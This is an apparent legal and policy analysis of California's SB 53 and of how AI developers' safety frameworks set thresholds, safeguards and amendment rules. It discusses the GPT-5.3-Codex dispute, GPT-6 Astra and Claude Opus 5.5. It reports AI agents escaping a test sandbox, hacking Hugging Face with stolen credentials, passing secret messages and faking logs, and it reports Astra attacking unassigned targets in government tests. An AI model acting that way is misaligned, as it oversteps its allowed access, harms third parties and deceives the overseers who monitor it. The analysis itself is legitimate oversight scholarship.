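A developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less, for example by making a safeguard optional. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to put safeguards in place before releasing any model it rates "High" in any risk category. Under the framework, a trusted access program, which gives vetted users the more dangerous functions, is only one potential safeguard. OpenAI would therefore break its promise if it released such a model with no safeguards, but might not if it used automated monitoring without a trusted access program.

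Undefined terms also leave room for argument. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that further evaluations had shown the launch to be safe. A week after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

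A score that nearly triples looks like a material increase. Google could reply that one test does not measure performance in general, and the phrase "material increase" does not rule out that reply. If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise even though outsiders could not see the results, because promising to evaluate does not require publishing them.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, has a similar problem. It depends partly on whether a model can exploit previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading they had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company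 has …*). But he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" might require a model to exploit a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether its models met the definition.

A framework can also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. For example, Birch, the other invented firm, might write that it "may reduce these safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without them". Birch could then drop a safeguard after a rival's release and still comply with its framework, without amending it or explaining the decision. Its safeguards might end up no stronger than those of its least careful competitor.

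SB 53 does not forbid such a clause, and there is a serious argument for it. If a rival's model already gives everyone instructions for a weapon, Birch prevents little harm by refusing to give them too. But help that a rival's chatbot already provides still counts under the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can get elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model. The argument also fails for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's dangerous model does not make Birch's any safer.

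The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal government body, even if the developer's framework does not mention this exception. If a military contract required a model without a safeguard that Alder had promised for all its models, Alder could follow the contract without risking the state penalty.

### Changing the framework

When a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the justification to be good. A developer could justify dropping a test by saying that its competitors do not run it and that it was delaying releases, though this would be embarrassing. A change that is not material needs no explanation, and the Act does not define "material".

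The deadline also lets a developer change its rules before it tells the public. Suppose Alder raises its threshold from 50% to 70% on 1 March, and on 2 March releases a model that scored 65%, without the blocking program. It publishes the new framework on 31 March. Alder would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of the release. The Attorney General could reply that the Act requires compliance with a published framework, so the old threshold applied until Alder published the new one. The text does not clearly favour either side. Alder would also have to publish a transparency report by 2 March with a summary of its assessments and the other steps it took under its framework, so the change might be hard to conceal until 31 March.

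A later amendment does not excuse an earlier breach. If Alder releases the model in breach of the old threshold and raises the threshold three days later, it has still failed to comply with the framework in force on the release date. A company that finds a rule inconvenient therefore has good reason to change it before the next release, or to argue that its critics have misread it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

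OpenAI made an argument of that second kind in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

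The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out some of the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a High rating. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, such as deceiving the company, hiding abilities or sabotaging safety research. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

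OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interpreted the framework to require the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

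The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. She also notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

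If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework regardless of how much autonomy the model had. If OpenAI is right, a court would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, or perhaps only whether OpenAI followed its own process for assessing it. A safeguard is much harder to enforce when the framework makes it depend on the company's judgement rather than on a fact.

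A court would also have to decide who should benefit from an ambiguity in the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them. OpenAI could respond that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking a rule that did not clearly forbid what they did, but that response is weaker when the company wrote the rule itself.

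OpenAI did not need to amend its framework if the clarification in the system card only explained what the framework already meant. But if the clarification changed that meaning, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification. A company cannot safely treat a system card as an amendment, because the Act sets separate requirements for the two documents.

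The Preparedness Framework may not be legally binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. The answer depends on whether the document is part of the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53. In the reply Nolan reported in February, OpenAI argued about what the document meant and did not claim that it fell outside the Act.

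No public record shows that any authority has ruled on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could not sue, because the Act gives private groups no right to do so. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the offence in section 22757.15, but the laws cited in its title are the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute.

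The July attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence, at least for its newer models. The models involved reportedly worked independently for days, so it would be hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put the misalignment safeguards in place.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has avoided some of this uncertainty by separating its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) explained that the older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain Anthropic's "voluntary safety policy" and reflect what the company considered best practice, even where this differed from the law.

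Anthropic's older policy promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would put certain safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026, the company published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause if it could not meet its safety requirements. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

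Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it could have been forced into a very costly slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

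If the voluntary policy is outside SB 53, the Act did not require Anthropic to follow it or to justify dropping the pledge. Gallagher criticises the arrangement because the detailed commitments are voluntary, while the binding document is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the binding document sets out its tiers for evaluating dangerous abilities, its approach to mitigations, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

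The Attorney General could argue that the Act covers Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the policy seems to fit the definition, even though Anthropic calls it voluntary. However, the Act requires a large developer to publish "a" framework and penalizes it for breaking "its own" framework. Both phrases most naturally refer to the document the company publishes to comply with the Act. If a court accepted the broader reading, companies could be penalized for breaking any safety policy they publish, which might lead them to publish fewer.

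Even under the broader reading, SB 53 would not have stopped the rewrite. Anthropic published the new version, and Karnofsky gave reasons for it, so the company may have done roughly what the amendment rule requires. The law does not prevent a company from dropping a promise to pause, even one in its binding framework.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the Act would ensure that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". It meant transparency practices such as publishing a framework and system cards, not its pledge to pause. The company abandoned that pledge openly.

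A voluntary policy can still create some legal risk, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If a company falsely claimed in a voluntary policy that it tested every model for a particular danger, the Attorney General could sue. But a company that openly stops running a test has not made a false statement.

### Does the rule reward vague promises?

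SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible, because a precise and demanding framework is much easier to break than a vague one, and the Act doesn't reward precision. Johnston of the Midas Project described the minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about following it.

Precise limits in a framework make violations easier to prove. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the Attorney General would have had a strong case based on two published numbers. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, the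 two sides were still arguing about what the framework meant.

Anthropic's separate compliance document is the best evidence that the incentive has affected how companies write, but it is not conclusive. A company might want one short document that satisfies several governments and another that it can revise as the science changes. The Midas Project looks for broken and weakened promises, so its examples are not a representative sample of what developers do. Gallagher concludes that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules", but evidence from four companies over about a year cannot establish that. She also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that the effectiveness of those frameworks was uncertain.

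Customers might counteract the incentive by choosing developers with clear commitments. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its systems has good reason to ask what happens if the agent misbehaves. But customers would bear only a small part of the harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack on someone else, so they have less reason to pay for safeguards against these. They can also judge a model's coding ability more easily than its safeguards. Karnofsky's and Kaplan's explanations suggest that competition was pushing Anthropic towards weaker commitments, despite its reputation for safety.

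Courts could interpret unclear promises against the companies that wrote them. Companies would then gain little from ambiguous wording and might prefer to be clear. A court could also find that an extremely vague framework does not describe the company's approach and so does not comply with SB 53. But courts can do these things only if the Attorney General sues. Even then, a judge can decide what "material increase" means but cannot turn "we may use outside testers" into a duty to use them.

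The duty to justify changes in public probably discourages some companies from weakening a detailed framework, because journalists and lawmakers can compare the old and new versions. It does little about a framework that was vague from the beginning. If Birch never promises to pause, it won't have to explain dropping that promise. The duty may even strengthen the incentive to be vague, since a company that makes precise promises will have to revise and justify them more often.

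Requiring a minimum level of detail would address the problem more directly, because a company could no longer lower its legal risk by leaving things out. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it similarly argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. More detail would make broken promises easier to identify, but a developer could still set a precise threshold that its models would never reach.

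## What thresholds, tests and safeguards have developers chosen?

None of the five big US developers has published anything as thin as the hypothetical one-page framework above. OpenAI's and Google's documents run to 20 pages each. The companies disagree about which users they should worry about, how much harm counts as severe and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. At least four of the five leave the final judgement about what the test results mean to their own staff.

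### The documents and their dates

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no version number or date, as its framework under SB 53. The High and Critical levels in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute come from OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of 15 April 2025. The two overlap, and the SB 53 document refers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

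Anthropic's binding Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 sets out tiers for weapons, cyber offence, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The company's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. METR's online archive, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of the voluntary policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, is the second version of what Meta previously called its Frontier AI Framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 June 2026, follows a version dated 31 December 2025.

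### Thresholds, tests and decision-makers

The table shortens the companies' wording. Red-teaming means having experts try to make a model do harm. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for its current set of stronger protections.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Tier 2: helps novices create known threats. Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without humans | Non-novel: significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons of catastrophic potential. Novel: substitutes for scarce world-class specialists | Tracked level: help to low- or medium-resourced actors risks significant harm. Critical level: such help adds expected harm at severe scale | Model would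 substantially contribute to a scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome |
| Cyberattack | Tier 2: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and use of software flaws. Tier 3: does so unaided against many hardened critical systems, or devises and runs new kinds of attack | No threshold in the voluntary policy; tiers in the compliance framework | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Same test as for weapons |
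| Tests | Automated proxy tests, backed by red-teaming and expert advice | No tests fixed in advance; evidence goes into periodic risk reports | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold just below each critical level | No fixed set; automated tests, red-teaming and uplift studies, usually before safeguards |
| Safeguards | Chosen case by case; none tied to a tier | Non-novel: ASL-3 protections. Novel: the same protections over more uses | Recommended security level, plus safeguards and a written safety case at the critical level | Measures set by the risk level that Meta assigns |
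| Release decision | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; the Preparedness Framework covers the rest | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

xAI is missing from the table because it organises its framework around model behaviours. xAI sorts these into abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals); concerning propensities, such as deceiving users; and dual-use capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills. The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), started from two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and promised quantitative thresholds. The limit on lying that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded in 2025 would belong under concerning propensities.

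OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their published descriptions contain no figures. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate the danger. It has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, though the framework does not give those scores. OpenAI also treats the test results as only one input to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were.

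Anthropic used to commit to more specific methods. In October 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance. It also dropped two rules of thumb, which were to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between tests. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can no longer look up a number and check whether a model exceeded it.

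Meta has no fixed set of tests either, and chooses them based on what a model can do. For example, it would typically test the cyber abilities of a model that writes good code. Meta promises that its preparedness reports, which serve as its transparency reports, will cover the time and resources spent on testing, the access given to internal and external evaluators, and comparisons with human experts where available. Lawmakers removed similar requirements from SB 53 before passing it.

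In April 2026, Google narrowed the clause behind the Deep Think dispute. A material increase in performance now requires new evaluations only if Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Google could therefore decide that even a jump like Deep Think's does not require new evaluations.

### Where one ability would get different treatment

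The four companies in the table agree most closely on models that could help a novice make a known pathogen. If a model could guide a student with basic training through making a dangerous known virus, OpenAI would put it in Tier 2 and Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 protections. Google and Meta would probably treat it as having reached their thresholds too. The companies diverge when the user, the scale of harm or the field changes.

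Suppose a model is no use to students but lets a well-funded state laboratory design a new pathogen in half the usual time. OpenAI would ask whether the model "can enable an expert to develop" a highly dangerous new threat, and might well put it in Tier 3. Anthropic would ask whether the model can stand in for one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, the laboratory would otherwise have to recruit. The answer could be no if the laboratory already employs such specialists and the model only speeds up its work. Google's thresholds for these weapons mention only low- and medium-resourced actors, so the model would reach neither of them as worded. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if it has reached none of the company's thresholds.

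The thresholds also differ in the scale of harm they require. A chemical attack that kills 60 people is above SB 53's line of 50 deaths. OpenAI's Tier 2 covers help with any known chemical or biological threat, whatever the number of victims. Anthropic's threshold requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and Google separates severe harm from significant harm without giving a number for either. If Google classed this attack as significant, a model that could help with it would reach only the tracked level. Google would still review the remaining risk, but it would not have to write a safety case, the structured argument that its safeguards are good enough.

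The widest gap on cyberattacks is between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 if it could carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended companies. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no row for cyberattacks in its table of thresholds, though its compliance framework has tiers for them. Anthropic reserves the voluntary policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. A billion-dollar cyberattack can therefore be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but fall outside the voluntary policy, which is more detailed than the compliance framework.

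The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed when someone releases a better chatbot. If they rose with each release, every new model could look harmless compared with the last one.

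Google can still consider the rising baseline at a later step, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It may then take into account that a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is a milder version of the competitor clause in Birch's invented framework. Anthropic also allows arguments based on what competitors do, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a role in governing the company, must both approve the risk report.

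Developers also differ in how they secure model weights. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for weapons or cyberattack. The number comes from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and the plus stands for added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic, by contrast, has excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025, because it judges that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk. Google's recommendation is not binding, and the company may accept a lower level if its security matches what others apply to similar models.

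### GPT-6 Astra: from test result to release

The events that led to the first Critical designation began with a sharp rise in test scores. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into practice systems to find hidden data. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level.

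On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

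OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule, and commits the company only to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Given the same ambiguous results, OpenAI could declare that a threshold had been crossed while Anthropic declared that it had not.

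OpenAI's SB 53 document lists no safeguards for Tier 3, whose wording on software flaws matches the company's definition of Critical. OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI chose to give users different levels of access to the model's abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, and OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The launch came less than four weeks after the first warning.

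OpenAI's own staff therefore ran the evaluations cited in August, chose the standard of proof, picked the safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. The clearest outside check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version of Astra. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

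That test is more relevant to whether Astra stays within its instructions than to whether it meets the definition of Critical. It also could not measure how well the filters work, because the institute ran it without them. The public learned the result 25 days after the rollout began.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company found that the model met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not its threshold for novel ones (CB-2).

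Under the policy, CB-1 calls for the ASL-3 protections. These include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and controls against the theft of model weights. Anthropic already had these protections and had promised to maintain or improve them, so the CB-1 finding did not call for a new kind of safeguard.

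The judgement about CB-2 was probably the harder one, because the threshold depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for rare human expertise. Anthropic had faced the same question in June. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true under Anthropic's definition, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Under OpenAI's Tier 3 wording, a model that gives experts that much help would be at least a serious candidate for the tier.

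Anthropic had revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May, two weeks before it published that finding. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". That one line does not show whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to reach, or whether any model's result depended on it. METR's archive has both the old and new texts.

A finding that Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would have required Anthropic only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, work out the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share its advice on those routes with policymakers. Anthropic lists tougher measures, including security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, separately as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

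The policy did not require anyone outside the company to check the finding. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

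In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta also concluded that the model, its first release under its new framework, posed acceptable remaining risk when deployed within Meta AI, the company's assistant. This conclusion applies to that setting, and Meta says it would update a report if a model moved from closed deployment to an open release, in which anyone can download the weights.

### Outside comparisons and grades

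Few outside comparisons of these documents measure how strict a threshold is. METR recorded which elements appear in 12 companies' policies and found that all 12 included provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Because METR recorded only whether an element was present, a demanding threshold and a lax one count the same.

In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the policies of eight companies with the EU code of practice. The code asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk and an explanation of how they guide decisions. The institute listed a framework for each of the five US companies and none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

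*Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a companion document from the Future of Life Institute, describes Meta as listing examples of safeguards without prescribing a fixed set, and xAI as referring to safeguards in general terms. It also reports that when a model reached the cyberattack alert threshold in Google's early-warning system, Google tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. This is evidence that a threshold can change what a company does before a model becomes dangerous. Google may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

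These comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all replaced the versions that the institute examined in November 2025, and OpenAI has said it is rewriting its own. The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies using a set of indicators and an independent review panel. It came out before Astra and Opus 5.5, and a company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether one threshold is in the right place.

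### What the companies agree on

Developers have largely converged on which risks to cover. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. Meta's April 2026 framework, which the company presented as more rigorous, fits this pattern because it added a section on loss of control. OpenAI, Google and Meta also all end by asking whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and none defines "acceptable" with a number.

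The companies agree less on which other risks to cover. OpenAI and Google include large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, though both call their work on it exploratory, while Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for it. The companies also differ in how clearly they identify who is responsible. Anthropic and Meta name the positions that decide on a release, but Meta's text is inconsistent. One passage lets either of two officials approve a release, and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Google refers to governance functions without saying who sits on them.

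SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the frameworks cover them unevenly. Meta's weapons category covers only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI's category name includes nuclear and radiological threats, but its two higher tiers describe only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. Those are plausible reasons to put biology first, but a framework with no nuclear threshold at all is open to the same objection as the invented one-page framework.

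## Does SB 53 ever require a developer to stop?

No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to stop training, using or selling a model, even one the developer considers catastrophically dangerous. A developer has a duty to stop only if it promised to in its own framework.

The Act applies during training, but it doesn't require a developer to pause when tests at that stage give alarming results. A developer may finish a training run even if it finds halfway through that the model has crossed the developer's own highest threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to switch a model off, but SB 53 does not.

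The Act's one condition on release is that the developer publish a transparency report, and a developer can meet it even if the report describes a serious danger. Suppose Birch's tests show that its new model would probably help a novice make a pathogen, and Birch says so in its report and releases the model the same day. Birch has met its duty to publish and has misled nobody, so it would break the Act only if its framework ruled out the release. The Attorney General could argue that a framework allowing such a release is not a set of protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risk, but a court might not agree.

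The state cannot order a halt under the Act either. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, and the Attorney General sues for penalties. None of them may inspect a model, suspend a release or stop a training run. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The whistleblower provisions allow injunctions to protect employees, so a judge could use them to stop a company from retaliating against a researcher who had warned about a training run, but not to stop the run itself.

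### A promise to stop

SB 53 can make it unlawful for a developer to continue only if the developer's own framework commits it to stop. Suppose Alder writes in its framework that it will stop training any model that scores above 90% on its biology test until outside experts approve its safeguards. If a model scores 93% and Alder keeps training it without that approval, Alder has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

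A promise to stop training is also harder to check than a promise about a product, because customers may notice a missing filter but only people inside the company can see whether a training run has continued. The state would probably need a tip from an employee to learn of a secret run, so the lack of systematic verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised matters more for a promise to stop training.

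OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 promises to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls to match. But OpenAI decides whether a model is at that level and which safeguards are enough, so it largely controls when a halt begins and ends. It is also unclear whether that document binds OpenAI under SB 53.

Most company policies call for more protection once a model crosses a threshold. METR found that as models approach a threshold, the policies call for tighter security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

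### What follows an incident report

Reporting a critical safety incident doesn't require a developer to stop. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, so a few sentences could be enough. The developer need not explain the cause or say how it will prevent a repeat. It may update the report later but doesn't have to.

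The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident report, though the Act sets no deadline. The office or the Attorney General may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, combined annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The Act gives the office no power to demand more information, require a repair or take the model out of use.

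If a model escapes its developer's control and injures ten people, the developer must report this, but SB 53 lets it keep the model running before and after the report. If lives are still at imminent risk, the developer must also alert an authority such as the police. The authority could use its powers under other laws, but SB 53 gives it no new ones.

Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's portal, but the office may choose not to review their reports. A company attacked by an AI agent could therefore alert the state directly, with no assurance that an official would look into it.

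### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

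OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get answers to a test OpenAI was running. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, Pho reported in Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI linked it to its test. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

To count as a critical safety incident, the attack needed to meet only one of the four parts of SB 53's definition.

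| Part of the definition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably not, because there was no reported damage on the scale of $1 billion |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but there were no reported injuries |
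| Deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, showing increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

The attack was the kind of event the second part covers, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Stolen data could count as damage, since the Act's definition of property includes intangible property, but the harm was too small to qualify. One injury would have been enough for the third part, so if the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

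The fourth part does not require harm. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer that would interfere with monitoring.

OpenAI could reply that the behaviour happened during an evaluation. The Act excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, and KQED itself noted that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with reduced safeguards invites models to break through security, but that argument is weaker for the fake logs, which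 were not part of the task.

The last condition is harder to judge. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the Act sets no baseline for measuring the increase. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and an official could reasonably conclude that this was far from a billion-dollar disaster. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI itself described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. That description would make it hard for the company to deny that the attack revealed a greater risk.

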